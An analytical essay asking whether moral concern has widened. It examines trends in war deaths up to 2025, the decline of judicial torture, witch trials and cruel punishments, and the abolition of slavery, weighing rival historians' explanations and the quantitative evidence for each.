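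Spagat and colleagues used a newer database, Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, including civil and colonial ones. It includes wars with at least 500 battlefield deaths, whether or not a European power recognized the combatants. An average of 1.34 of these wars began each year through 1950. At that rate, about 82 would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, the chance of so few would be less than 1 in 10,000.

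There is no such gap for the largest wars. Ten wars killed more than 100,000 soldiers in battle between 1800 and 1950, and four did so between 1951 and 2011, or about one every fifteen years in both periods. Spagat and colleagues warn that their test could easily miss a real decline among large wars. Even for wars above the median size, the test has less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent fall.

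### How often wars start and how far they go

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller separated how often states start conflicts from how far those conflicts escalate. He found that states began using force against one another less often after the Cold War, but not during it. He also compared the sizes of wars before and after the Second World War and found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate.

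The Project Mars data show a similar pattern of escalation, but an earlier fall in the number of wars. Of the 203 wars that began by 1950, 48 per cent killed more than 4,178 soldiers, the median for the whole period, compared with 57 per cent of the 49 that began later. So wars became rarer, but the ones that started were no smaller in absolute terms.

The distinction matters because leaders may have become more reluctant to start wars without becoming more merciful once they are fighting. In that case, a giant war would be less likely in any given century, but each war that began would be as dangerous as before. In the made-up example above, reducing the number of wars in a century from fifty to twenty-five lowers the chance of a giant one from 39 to 22 per cent.

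### The wars of 2025

Most of these databases end before 2012, and the years since have been worse. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*) counted 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. In a state-based conflict, at least one side is a government and the fighting kills at least 25 people in a year. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most since 1992.

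The number of conflicts is at a record high partly because there are more countries. The United Nations had 55 members at the end of 1946 and has 193 now, so there are more governments for rebels to fight and more borders to dispute. But dividing the number of conflicts by the number of possible pairs of countries would overcorrect. Pairs of UN members have increased from 1,485 to 18,528, and most, such as Bolivia and Nepal, have nothing to fight about. Clauset warns that this adjustment makes war appear to decline even if wars are as common as ever.

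Deaths also rose sharply. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, while Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg put the 2024 total at almost 160,000. At least 94,700 of the 2025 deaths were in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Another 76,500 people died in what Uppsala calls one-sided violence, in which governments or armed groups deliberately kill civilians. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, reports 14,200 such deaths in 2024 and attributes the increase to Sudan, where a paramilitary alliance massacred civilians after capturing the city of El Fasher.

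With a world population of about 8.2 billion, 244,600 deaths is a rate of 3 per 100,000. The table compares this rate with those for 2019 and the world wars. The 2019 death total comes from *Organized violence 1989–2020, with a special emphasis on Syria*, by Pettersson, Davies and colleagues. The world war rates use Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimates, averaged over the calendar years of each war.

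| Period | Deaths per year | World population | Deaths per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, 1914–18 | 3.1 million | 1.8 billion | 174 |
| Second World War, 1939–45 | 10.4 million | 2.3 billion | 452 |
| 2019 | 76,300 | 7.8 billion | 1 |
| 2025 | 244,600 | 8.2 billion | 3 |

The rate tripled in six years but was still about 150 times lower than during the Second World War. Part of that gap comes from definitions, since the world-war totals may include deaths from hunger and disease that Uppsala would leave out. But even if Uppsala missed two thirds of the killings in 2025, the rate would be only 9 per 100,000 people. The Rwandan genocide alone, which killed 500,000 to 800,000 people when the world's population was 5.6 billion, brought the 1994 rate to between 9 and 14.

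Researchers may also revise recent totals. In *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*, Davies, Engström and colleagues reported 310,000 deaths for 2022, which would make that year deadlier than 2025. But in the PRIO ranking that DW reported, the only years since the end of the Cold War deadlier than 2025 are 1994 and 2021.

### Counts or rates?

Whether war has declined since the nineteenth century can depend entirely on whether one counts total deaths or deaths per head of population. In the Project Mars data, nearly one and a half times as many soldiers died in battle per year after 1950 as in the nineteenth century, but the nineteenth-century rate per head of world population was more than double the later one. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, studied 570 wars and also found that the result depended on the measure. The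 estimated probability that war had declined was never above 37 per cent using total deaths, but was at least 66 per cent for the period from 1947 using deaths per head.

Spagat and colleagues defend measuring war deaths relative to population by comparing war with homicide. India had more than twelve times as many murders as El Salvador in 2018, but its murder rate was less than a sixteenth as high, and someone choosing where to live would want to know the rate. Clauset objects that dividing by world population treats everyone on Earth as equally likely to add to any war, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Because the world's population has grown so much, dividing by it nearly always produces a decline.

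Death rates measure an ordinary person's safety better than raw counts do, but they can mislead about moral concern. A massacre of 10,000 people was 0.4 deaths per 100,000 of the world's population in 1950 and would be 0.12 today, even if the killers had no more moral concern. Raw counts can err in the other direction, since a larger population can raise more armies. A better denominator would be the number of people who had the power and a motive to kill, but nobody has those figures.

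Comparisons over many centuries are even less reliable because old death tolls are uncertain. Pinker used an estimate of 36 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China. Cirillo and Taleb's sources give estimates as low as 8 million, and much of the apparent loss may be people whom tax officials had stopped counting. Depending on the estimate, the rebellion killed between 3 and 15 per cent of the world's population.

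The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that battle deaths have fallen partly because doctors now save soldiers who would once have died of their wounds. Spagat and colleagues reply that the lives saved by medicine are a real part of the decline. That is fair if the question is how deadly war is, but better care for an army's own wounded doesn't show that it has become more concerned about the enemy.

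### Could fear have produced the peace?

Even if war did decline after 1950, fear of enemy weapons could explain the decline without any greater concern for foreigners. Spagat and colleagues draw on Cold War historians who see the Korean War of 1950–53 as the turning point. North Korea tried to conquer the South with Soviet and Chinese support, then American, South Korean and other UN forces tried to conquer the North. Both attempts ended in catastrophe, and the war came close to going nuclear. Many American policymakers had thought a nuclear war was winnable, but during and just after the Korean War they came to favour coexistence. The two sides kept fighting for influence at the edges of their territory but largely left each other's core alone.

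The location of the later wars also suggests that fear kept the peace more than sympathy did. The great powers avoided war with one another while, as van Weezel notes, Asia became the main battlefield of the Cold War. If concern for foreigners had been the main cause of the peace, it should have protected Vietnamese villagers at least as well as Russians, who had missiles. A balance of power can break down. The historian Azar Gat points out that the great powers had two long periods of peace in the nineteenth century, and the second ended in 1914.

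Buckle thought moral feelings had contributed very little to the peace of his own day. He credited the economists' case for trade, the spread of steam travel, and gunpowder, which left fighting to professional soldiers. The evidence on trade is still mixed. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* (2024) re-examined a study of lesser military disputes, this time looking at wars, and found no effect from either trade or alliances. The political scientist John Mueller thinks people have gradually come to see war as stupid. That would be a change in attitudes, but it need not reflect concern for the other side, since people can think a war stupid because of the harm to their own.

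UN peacekeeping is better evidence of concern, because governments send soldiers to protect strangers even though they often have little at stake. Spagat and colleagues attribute the decline partly to peacekeeping, the end of most colonial wars, and a shift since Vietnam towards less brutal methods of fighting. Massacres of civilians are also more informative than battles between armies, since the victims usually cannot fight back. But this one-sided killing rose more than fivefold between 2024 and 2025, largely because of events in a single city, so its yearly totals are also too erratic to show a trend over a few decades.

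## Why did Europe abandon judicial torture, witch trials and cruel punishments?

A prisoner on the rack is as helpless as a civilian facing a militia, so courts' treatment of prisoners should be better evidence of moral concern than murder rates or battle deaths. Pinker groups the decline of torture, witch trials and cruel punishments with the abolition of slavery as the "humanitarian revolution", which he places mainly in the eighteenth century. The first three declined at quite different times. Most witch trials were over by 1700, rulers banned torture mostly between 1750 and 1800, and France still guillotined people in public in 1939. A single wave of compassion does not easily explain those dates, and each decline has other possible explanations.

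### Torture and the law of proof

Judicial torture was a court's use of pain to obtain a confession or the names of accomplices, not to punish. Most continental courts followed Roman-canon law, which medieval jurists had built from Roman and church law. A judge could impose the ordinary penalty for a serious crime, usually death, only with full proof, meaning a confession or two eyewitnesses. If one neighbour saw a man run from a house with a bloody knife, and searchers then found the victim's purse under his bed, a modern jury would probably convict him. A Roman-canon judge still needed a second witness to convict, but he had enough evidence to order torture and try for a confession.

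*Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France* (Johnson and Koyama, 2014) describes the limits that the German imperial code of 1532 set on judicial torture. Interrogators were to avoid leading questions, could repeat the torture only a certain number of times, and had to look for details that "no innocent person can know". Local judges often ignored these limits.

Nobody has a reliable count of how many people were tortured across Europe, and the practice varied widely. England relied on juries, which could convict without full proof, and only about eighty warrants for torture are known from the century after 1540, most of them from the king's council. Kennedy argues in *Torture in Early Modern Scotland* that torture there was also rarer and more controversial than its reputation suggests.

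An anonymous blog post, *Decline of Routine Torture* (2023), dates the abolition of judicial torture to 1754 in Prussia, 1770 in Denmark, 1776 in Austria, 1780 in France and 1798 in the Netherlands. In 1780, however, the French crown ended only torture before the verdict, and courts could torture condemned prisoners for the names of accomplices until 1788.

### Reformers or lesser penalties?

In the traditional account, writers shamed rulers into abolition. The historian Lynn Hunt, in *Human Rights and the Rejection of Torture*, dates the campaign from Montesquieu's attack on torture in 1748. Voltaire joined the campaign after 1762, when a court in Toulouse tortured and executed Jean Calas, a Protestant merchant, for a murder he had almost certainly not committed. The most influential book was *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) by Cesare Beccaria, a young Milanese jurist. Beccaria argued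 that torture is unnecessary when a man's guilt is certain and may torment an innocent person when it is not. He added that torture tests physical endurance rather than truth, so a strong criminal goes free while a weak innocent man condemns himself.

The dates only partly fit this account. Prussia banned torture ten years before Beccaria's book appeared, although its king, Frederick II, was a friend of Voltaire and familiar with such ideas.

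In *Torture and the Law of Proof*, the legal historian John Langbein (1977) dismissed the traditional account as a fairy tale. He argued that courts had been using torture less and less since the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, long before its abolition, because they no longer needed it. States had developed new punishments such as forced labour, transportation overseas and imprisonment. Roman-canon law already let a judge impose a penalty milder than the ordinary one, called extraordinary punishment, when the evidence was convincing but incomplete. With the new punishments available, the judge in the example above could send his suspect to row in the galleys without a confession. Torture stayed legal, but courts had much less use for it, so rulers gave up little by banning it.

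If Langbein is right, the decline of torture both helped and harmed suspects. In principle, a man who endured torture without confessing had cleared himself. Under the new practice he was not tortured, but he might spend ten years as a galley rower on evidence that had once been too weak to convict him. Courts convicted more people this way, which gave states a good reason to prefer the new practice whether or not they objected to inflicting pain.

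Mirjan Damaška, a scholar of comparative law, replied in a 1978 review that judges had been able to impose lesser punishments on incomplete proof long before the seventeenth century, so this power alone cannot explain why torture declined when it did. Langbein can answer that the new penalties made the old power more useful. But punishment on incomplete proof usually stopped short of death. A judge who wanted to hang a suspect but lacked two witnesses therefore still had a use for torture until its abolition, and someone had to persuade rulers to forbid it in those cases too.

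Unlike courts on the continent, Swedish courts never made torture a regular part of criminal procedure. *The Svea Court of Appeal in the Early Modern Period* mentions several failed attempts to legalise it in the early seventeenth century. In 1604 the Council of the Realm rejected one, reasoning that Swedish law required witnesses and full proof, and that courts should condemn nobody on a confession made under torture. The historian Heikki Pihlajamäki attributes the difference partly to who ran the courts. On the continent, professional judges tortured suspects as part of a secret, written procedure, whereas Swedish lower courts sat in public and were made up mostly of laymen.

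Suspects in Sweden still faced abuse, though. Legal History Blog's *Surrency Prize to Pihlajamaki on Torture in Sweden* (2008) summarises Pihlajamaki's account of "hard prison", in which jailers handcuffed a suspect and hung him on a wall until he confessed. The crown banned torture repeatedly in the 1680s, mainly to bring local courts under its control. The law code of 1734 again forbade judges to torment people into confessing, but let them use harsh imprisonment in serious cases. As late as 1757, ten women on trial for witchcraft were tortured. Runesson's *Jag må nu dö medan jag har förståndet qwar* studies what they told a review court when they sought redress three years later.

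The Swedish evidence supports Langbein on one point. Sweden adopted lesser penalties for half-proved crimes together with the Roman-canon rules of proof, so its courts never depended on torture as German courts had. The evidence also suggests that a government could suppress torture for administrative reasons. Neither explanation accounts well for why rulers across Europe publicly renounced torture in the 1770s and 1780s, when many of their courts seldom used it. The reformers probably did more to make torture disgraceful than to reduce its use.

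### Witch trials

In *Witch Trials* (2017), the economists Leeson and Russ use an estimate that courts tried at least 80,000 people for witchcraft between about 1520 and 1700 and executed about half of them. Their own database covers 43,240 people tried in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850, of whom 16,333 died. It undercounts deaths in some places, such as Sweden, where it records none although executioners killed about seventy people in the parish of Torsåker alone in 1675.

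Sixty per cent of the witch trials took place between 1560 and 1630, and more than half were within 300 miles of Strasbourg. They declined steeply from about 1650 and by 1700 were back at the level of the early sixteenth century. Louis XIV restricted prosecutions in 1682, and the British parliament repealed its witchcraft laws in 1736. A few trials came later, including that of Anna Göldi, whom the Swiss canton of Glarus beheaded in 1782. But the great majority were over before Montesquieu, Voltaire or Beccaria had published anything, so their campaigns cannot have ended the trials.

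Torture cannot explain the timing of the witch trials either, since it was legal from the thirteenth century to the late eighteenth, but it probably affected how many defendants died. In Switzerland, where some courts used inventive methods of torture, 58 per cent of the defendants in the database died.

Leeson and Russ think witch trials were a form of advertising. After the Reformation, Catholic and Protestant clergy competed for the same worshippers, and each side could show its power against the devil by prosecuting witches. Where one church had no serious rival, as in Spain and Italy, it had less need to advertise and could use its inquisition against heretics instead. The Peace of Westphalia of 1648 then fixed the religious boundaries of the German lands, which removed much of the reason to compete.

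To test this, they measured competition by counting the battles in Europe's wars of religion, 424 in all. Each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8 per cent more people on trial, or 3 per cent after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for trends common to all of them. The number of people on trial was not associated with battles one or two decades later, which makes a coincidence less likely. Cold weather had no statistically reliable effect, although it is a popular explanation because people blamed witches for ruined crops.

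Their totals for individual countries fit the theory less well. The table gives rates per million inhabitants, using populations in 1600.

| Country | People tried | Tried per million | Religious battles per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 9,796 | 9,796 | 4 |
| Scotland | 3,563 | 5,090 | 46 |
| Finland | 710 | 3,550 | 0 |
| Germany | 16,474 | 1,373 | 9 |
| England | 1,197 | 326 | 18 |
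| Netherlands | 369 | 246 | 36 |
| Spain | 1,949 | 229 | 1 |
| France | 4,159 | 225 | 4 |
| Ireland | 52 | 50 | 21 |
| Italy | 604 | 50 | 1 |

Religious battles on their own account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the number of people tried for witchcraft. Finland had no such battles but tried people at more than twice the German rate, while the Netherlands and Ireland had many battles and few witch trials. Battles may be a poor measure of religious competition, since clergy can compete for decades without fighting, as they did in Switzerland.

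### Sceptical judges

Johnson and Koyama explain the change through courts rather than churches. Witchcraft was very hard to prove under the ordinary rules, because nobody could produce two eyewitnesses to a pact with the devil. The French jurist Jean Bodin, who wrote a guide to the subject, complained that regular procedure would punish fewer than one witch in a million. Local judges therefore relaxed the rules, and one in the Basque country accepted the testimony of six-year-olds. These judges lived among frightened villagers who wanted trials, and each trial spread the fear to neighbouring districts. Royal ministers and higher courts had to deal with panics wherever they spread, so they had more reason to insist on the rules.

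France held more than 2,000 witch trials between 1550 and 1700. Johnson and Koyama compared regions by how much tax the crown raised per head, reasoning that a state able to collect taxes could also discipline its courts. Tax revenue per head that was one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical gap between a region and the average, was associated with half as many trials.

Leeson and Russ tested the same idea across six countries and found that higher taxes went with fewer defendants, but the link disappeared when they adjusted for population. This is weak evidence against the theory, because they had tax figures for only four decades in each country, and a national average is a poor measure of whether judges in a remote province obeyed Paris. England gives the theory some support. Its courts rarely used torture and tried few witches, except in East Anglia in the 1640s, when civil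 war had broken down central authority.

Scotland is a more serious problem for the idea that central control reduced witch trials. Its trials were more centralised than the French ones and followed fairly strict guidelines, yet it had one of the highest rates in Europe. King James VI had written a book on demonology. Central control evidently reduced witch trials only if the people at the centre doubted them, which leaves open why they came to doubt.

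### Does a change of factual belief count as wider concern?

Villagers had believed in witches for centuries without large witch hunts. In 1258 the pope had to issue a ruling to limit prosecutions. In the fifteenth century, theologians developed a theory that witches belonged to an organised satanic conspiracy, and printers spread it in manuals for judges. Across 553 central European cities, trials tended to begin after such manuals appeared and after nearby cities started trials. If a new belief helped to start the hunts, the loss of that belief could have ended them. Leeson and Russ themselves suggest that the scientific revolution ended the trials that continued after 1650.

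C. S. Lewis argued in *Mere Christianity* (1952) that we do not execute witches because we do not think there are any, and he saw no moral advance in that. If we really thought our neighbours had sold themselves to the devil and were using his power to kill, we would agree that such traitors deserved to die. On this view, the end of the trials has nothing to do with the moral circle, because a witch-hunter and a modern judge could care equally about innocent people and disagree only about who was innocent.

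Lewis's argument works for people living now but less well for the judges who stopped the trials. Many of them still believed in the devil and in witches, but doubted that a court could identify a witch without killing a great many innocent people. The German Jesuit Friedrich Spee had made that case in 1631, at the height of the hunts, arguing that torture would make almost anyone confess. A judge who believes in witches and still demands proper proof accepts a risk to the public to spare the accused. That gives the accused more weight, though some judges probably acted out of fear of disorder or dislike of the expense.

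One way to separate the effect of declining belief in witchcraft from that of growing concern for the accused would be to look at crimes that nobody doubted were real, such as poisoning. If courts had become more careful about the accused in general, they should have demanded better evidence in those cases too. Langbein's account suggests that they often convicted on less evidence instead. The end of the witch trials greatly benefited the women who made up most of the defendants, but wider moral concern can account for only a modest part of why the trials ended.

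### Hunt and Foucault on cruel punishment

Changes in how courts punished thieves and murderers are harder to explain by changes in factual belief, because courts did not doubt that such criminals existed. In 1750 a European executioner might burn a criminal, or break his limbs with an iron bar and leave him on a wheel, usually before a large crowd. England stopped burning women in 1790. France replaced its other forms of execution with beheading in 1791, while Prussia used the wheel until 1841. Britain moved hangings inside prisons in 1868.

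Executions were also frequent by later standards. Judges in England and Wales passed about 35,000 death sentences between 1770 and 1830, many of them for theft, and hangmen carried out about 7,000.

Hunt thinks the change came about because eighteenth-century Europeans began to regard each body as separate and inviolable, and to recognise in others the same passions and sympathies as their own. Novels helped by letting readers follow the inner lives of ordinary people, such as the servant girl in Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740). Hunt illustrates the older view with the French jurist Muyart de Vouglans, who defended torture and traditional punishments against Beccaria in 1780. He thought original sin had left people unable to control their passions, so the state had to contain them by force. His opponents believed that human nature was basically good and that education could cultivate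 it.

Modern evidence suggests that novels make readers only slightly kinder, though a small change could still have mattered. *Reading prosocial content in books and adolescents' prosocial behavior* cites a meta-analysis in which fiction slightly improved scores on tests of understanding others. It also cites three experiments on whether fiction changes attitudes and behaviour towards animals. The effect was positive in one and negative in two. A lifetime of reading novels might have a larger effect than one laboratory session. But most Europeans in 1780 read no novels, so Hunt's explanation works best for the small educated class that wrote the laws.

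The French philosopher Michel Foucault doubted that compassion was behind the reforms. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975) he compared the 1757 execution of Robert-François Damiens, who was pulled apart by horses for stabbing the French king, with the timetable of a Paris house for young offenders some eighty years later. He argued that a public execution displayed the king's power over anyone who challenged it, but was risky because the crowd might side with the condemned man. Prisons, with their schedules and constant supervision, controlled people more thoroughly and at less political risk. On his account, the reformers wanted punishment to work better and reach further, and gentler treatment was largely a by-product.

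The American doctor Benjamin Rush, one of Hunt's main examples, fits both theories well. In a 1787 pamphlet, he objected to public punishment because it destroyed spectators' sympathy. As Hunt says, he was concerned about feeling for others, but he worried at least as much about the spectators as about the man being whipped. He proposed a secluded house of punishment with labour and solitude, which is close to what Foucault described.

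Foucault's theory predicts that new forms of control would replace the old cruelty, and they largely did. Britain shipped about 160,000 convicts to Australia between 1788 and 1868 and built large prisons, some of which kept inmates in prolonged isolation. But replacing one punishment with another does not rule out concern for the people being punished. Most people would much rather lose seven years of freedom than die on the wheel, and reformers who wanted only control could have built prisons without abolishing the wheel. Foucault explains more convincingly why punishment moved out of sight than why it became less painful.

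### Counting words in plays

Hunt's argument rests on selected books and pamphlets. The psychologists Mauricio Martins and Nicolas Baumard tried to measure changes in feeling across a larger body of writing. They analysed about two thousand English and French plays spanning three hundred years, according to *The psychological origins of the first modern revolutions* (2020), an account by their institute, the ENS in Paris. They counted words about cooperation, including sympathetic emotions and trustworthy characters, and compared them with words about dominance.

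Martins and Baumard (2022) explain the method in *How to Develop Reliable Instruments to Measure the Cultural Evolution of Preferences*. They begin with words from modern psychological questionnaires and use software to find which other words appeared in similar contexts in the old texts. This step helps them exclude misleading words such as "brawn", which can mean strength but appeared in the plays alongside veal, anchovy and gingerbread. They then subtract the frequency of dominance words from the frequency of cooperation words and divide the result by the sum of the two. A play with 60 cooperation words and 40 dominance words would score 20 divided by 100, or 0.2, and one with equal numbers would score zero.

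The ratio rose over time in both countries, and it rose faster before the English Civil War began in 1642 and before the French Revolution of 1789. It also tended to rise after income per head grew. Martins and Baumard infer that prosperity made people more willing to cooperate, and that this helped bring about more democratic government.

The order of events counts against the view that the revolutions created the new attitudes, but it does not show that the attitudes caused the revolutions. The sample is only two revolutions, and literacy, trade and the size of cities were all growing in the same centuries. The word lists also lack the validation that modern ones have, because researchers cannot give questionnaires to early modern audiences. Martins and Baumard acknowledge that this leaves some uncertainty about what the lists measure. A related study of 847 plays, *Reproductive Strategies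 and Romantic Love in Early Modern Europe*, explicitly assumes that fiction reflects the psychology of its audience and supports this with evidence from people alive today, but playwrights also wrote for patrons and under censors.

The plays were also not compared with torture, witch trials or executions, which limits what they can show about the history of cruelty. The rise in friendlier language on the London stage before 1642 came just before the East Anglian witch hunt, the worst in England's history, and did not help the women whom villagers in Essex and Suffolk accused. The plays modestly support the idea that theatregoers' attitudes shifted before political institutions did, but they offer very little support for any particular explanation of penal reform.

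### Torture after abolition

Torture returned on a large scale in the twentieth century, though by the late nineteenth many Europeans had assumed it was finished. Stalin's police beat confessions out of prisoners, some of whom repeated them at show trials, and the Gestapo had written rules for what it called "sharpened interrogation". The French army tortured suspects during the Algerian war of 1954–62. After the attacks of September 2001, lawyers in the American justice department approved methods that included waterboarding, in which interrogators bring a prisoner close to drowning. The controversy led Langbein to add a new introduction to his book, comparing this newer law of torture with the old one.

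His original theory helps explain the pattern. If courts gave up torture because they no longer needed confessions, torture should return where officials badly want a confession or intelligence and think they can't get it another way. In most of these cases the torturers were policemen, soldiers or intelligence officers working outside the ordinary courts, who were apparently still tempted to use torture despite the reformers' arguments.

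The legal ban on torture is now much wider than it was in Beccaria's time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibited torture in 1948, and the United Nations Convention against Torture of 1984 allows no exception for war or public emergency. It also forbids courts to use statements obtained by torture, except as evidence against the torturer. More than 170 states have joined the convention. In 2015 the United States Congress restricted government interrogators to the techniques in an army manual, which excludes waterboarding.

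Many states that joined the convention still torture people, so the number of signatures is a better guide to what governments profess than to what they do. But torture is now kept secret. A German judge in 1600 had his clerk write down the torture and the answers in the official record, whereas officials who use torture today deny it, destroy the tapes or call it something else. They would have no reason to do so if the public no longer cared.

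## How did slavery and racial exclusion lose their legitimacy, and could they have kept it?

In 1750 slavery was legal in most of the world, and owners listed slaves in their wills and advertised for runaways in newspapers. European colonists in the Americas practised chattel slavery, in which the law made a person the property of an owner, who could sell or mortgage her and also owned her children. No country's law permits this today, and slave owners, like torturers, have to hide what they do. Slaves were profitable and usually could not strike back, so slavery's loss of legitimacy looks like wider moral concern. But many opponents of slavery gave up little by opposing it, and some governments ended it only under threat.

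### How opposition began

Doubts about slavery are much older than the movement against it. Roman jurists thought slavery was contrary to nature and existed only by human convention. Medieval Christians and Muslims generally refused to enslave members of their own faith, but accepted the enslavement of others. The historian Christopher Brown said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that before the eighteenth century people challenged particular practices, such as the Spanish enslavement of Native Americans, rather than slavery in general.

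The Society of Friends, or Quakers, a pacifist Protestant group, was the first community to reject slaveholding consistently. Some Quakers in the American colonies objected from the 1680s that slavery required violence and encouraged pride. Quakers had no priesthood, so the majority could not silence these dissenters as unorthodox, and by the 1770s Quaker meetings were expelling members who owned slaves. Quaker principles evidently had more effect where people depended less on slavery. Most of the Quakers who rejected slaveholding lived in places such as Pennsylvania, where slaves were a small minority and did much the same work as poor whites. In Barbados, where the whole economy depended on slaves growing sugar, Quakers never became important abolitionists.

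Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the American Revolution turned this private scruple into a political cause. When colonists claimed natural rights against the British Parliament, British writers called them hypocrites for owning slaves. The colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side was proposing to free anyone, but the quarrel made slavery look like the fault of particular people rather than a fact of life. Opposing it could therefore show that a person or nation was virtuous, which appealed to the British after they lost the war.

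In 1787 nine Quakers and three Anglicans founded a committee in London to abolish the slave trade. One of the Anglicans, Thomas Clarkson, made a national campaign his life's work, and in 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown doubts that information alone would have achieved this, because people had often been horrified to learn about the slave trade and then done nothing.

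### A century of abolitions

Enslaved people won the first large abolition. In 1791 they rose against their owners in Saint-Domingue, the richest French colony in the Americas. French officials there declared them free in 1793, and the government in Paris extended the decision to its other colonies the next year. Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, but the former slaves of Saint-Domingue defeated his army and founded Haiti in 1804.

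Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed an act to end slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. Although Parliament had decided that owning people was wrong, the act treated emancipation as a loss to slave owners and paid them £20 million, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending, or £25 for each person freed. The former slaves received nothing, and most had to go on working for their old owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

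| Place | Abolition | People enslaved shortly before | Payment to owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Domingue | 1793 | 500,000 | Haiti agreed in 1825 to pay 150 million francs |
| British colonies | 1833 | 800,000 | £20 million |
| French colonies | 1848 | 250,000 | 126 million francs |
| United States | 1865 | 4 million | None, except in Washington, D.C. |
| Brazil | 1888 | 700,000 | None |

In the United States, slavery and the opposition to it grew together. By 1804 every northern state had passed laws against slavery, most of them freeing people gradually, and by the late 1830s there were more than a thousand local antislavery societies. But the census counted 698,000 slaves in 1790 and 3.95 million in 1860. Their share of the population fell from 18 to 13 per cent only because the free population grew even faster. Most of the growth in the number of slaves came from births, since Congress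 had banned imports from 1808. Politicians found it easy to separate the slave trade from slavery itself. Martinez's *Slave Trade on Trial* quotes President Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves, condemning the trade in 1806 as a violation of human rights. Ending slavery took a civil war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers.

The last legal abolitions came much later. Ethiopia abolished slavery in 1942, and Saudi Arabia and Yemen did so in 1962. Mauritania announced abolition in 1980 but made owning people a crime only in 2007.

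### Was slavery already dying?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery when it was no longer profitable. In his account, profits from slavery had helped to finance British industry, but the sugar colonies declined after American independence, and industrialists who wanted free trade no longer had any use for them.

Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was flourishing when Parliament abolished it. Kaufmann and Pape's figures in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* support him. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. The decline came afterwards, with sugar production falling by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies over the next thirty-five years while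 it more than tripled in competing slave economies.

Most historians now reject the claim that falling profits caused the 1807 abolition. Brown adds that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. But Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, notes that Williams's point about free-market ideology has held up better than his point about profits. Economic change may also have weakened resistance to the 1833 act. By then Barbados and some other colonies had become less profitable, and a smaller share of the British elite had money in slavery.

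### What abolition cost Britain

After 1807 Britain spent sixty years trying to stop other countries from trading in slaves. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that abolition and this campaign together killed about 5,000 Britons, mostly through disease, and cost Britain 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

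Most of that 1.78 per cent was lost business. Each year the government spent only 0.05 per cent of national income on naval patrols, diplomacy and courts and 0.09 per cent on compensation to slave owners, and it lost 0.08 per cent in customs revenue. Its total share, 0.22 per cent, was about the same as the 0.23 per cent that rich countries gave in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996. Consumers paid another 0.24 per cent in higher sugar prices. The rest was trade that merchants, shippers and manufacturers gave up, and its true cost depends on how profitably they could use their ships and money elsewhere. The published items add up to 1.95 per cent, which is more than the stated total. The difference equals the entry for lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with another entry for goods sold to slave traders.

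Even with a lower total, the campaign is hard to explain as self-interest, because it helped Britain's competitors and caused disputes with France and the United States. But Kaufmann and Pape don't think concern for Africans was the main motive either. The core of the movement was middle-class Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw the slave trade as part of a corruption they wanted to remove from English society. They succeeded at several points because a mainstream party needed their votes. If this is right, people accepted large losses on behalf of strangers partly because they were worried about their own nation's sins.

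The patrols themselves freed relatively few people. According to *The British War on Slavery* (2025), they took up more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak and freed about 150,000 people, whereas slavers shipped an average of 525,000 across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850. Pressure on the buyers, Brazil and Cuba, worked better. Brazil passed an effective ban on the trade in 1850, after British warships attacked slave ships in its harbours, and Cuba enforced its own ban in 1867.

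### The part played by the enslaved

Many historians emphasise the part that enslaved people played in ending slavery through revolts, escapes and the testimony of former slaves such as Frederick Douglass. Accounts that concentrate on British campaigners can understate this. At Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work or took up arms, and the authorities killed about 500 of them. The rebellion helped persuade members of Parliament that Britain might lose the colony if it kept slavery. About 180,000 Black soldiers, most of them former slaves, later fought for the Union in the American Civil War.

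Resistance cannot by itself explain the timing of abolition, because slaves had rebelled and escaped for thousands of years. It could also set abolition back. Brown thinks French abolitionists struggled partly because the public associated their ideas with the violence in Haiti. But resistance made slavery harder to maintain at moments when governments were already divided over it. Where owners or governments gave way because they feared another revolt, abolition is evidence of the slaves' bargaining power, not of wider moral concern.

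### Could slavery have survived?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that slavery might still be legal and widespread if a few events had gone differently. He relies heavily on Brown, who considers the British abolition movement an accident of its time. Had the American colonies stayed in the empire, for example, the slaveholding lobby would have been larger and Parliament might have avoided such a divisive question. MacAskill leaves out most resistance by the enslaved. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* quotes him explaining that he is looking for the unexpected parts of the history.

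His most important evidence is that abolition essentially happened once and then spread. Jacques Pierre Brissot, who founded the French abolition society, got the idea from a visit to London, where he met Clarkson. Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade partly because officials expected Britain and France to end theirs and then put pressure on smaller countries. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes how a network of treaties against the slave trade, backed by military force, later extended from Europe to the Americas, the Arab world and both coasts of Africa.

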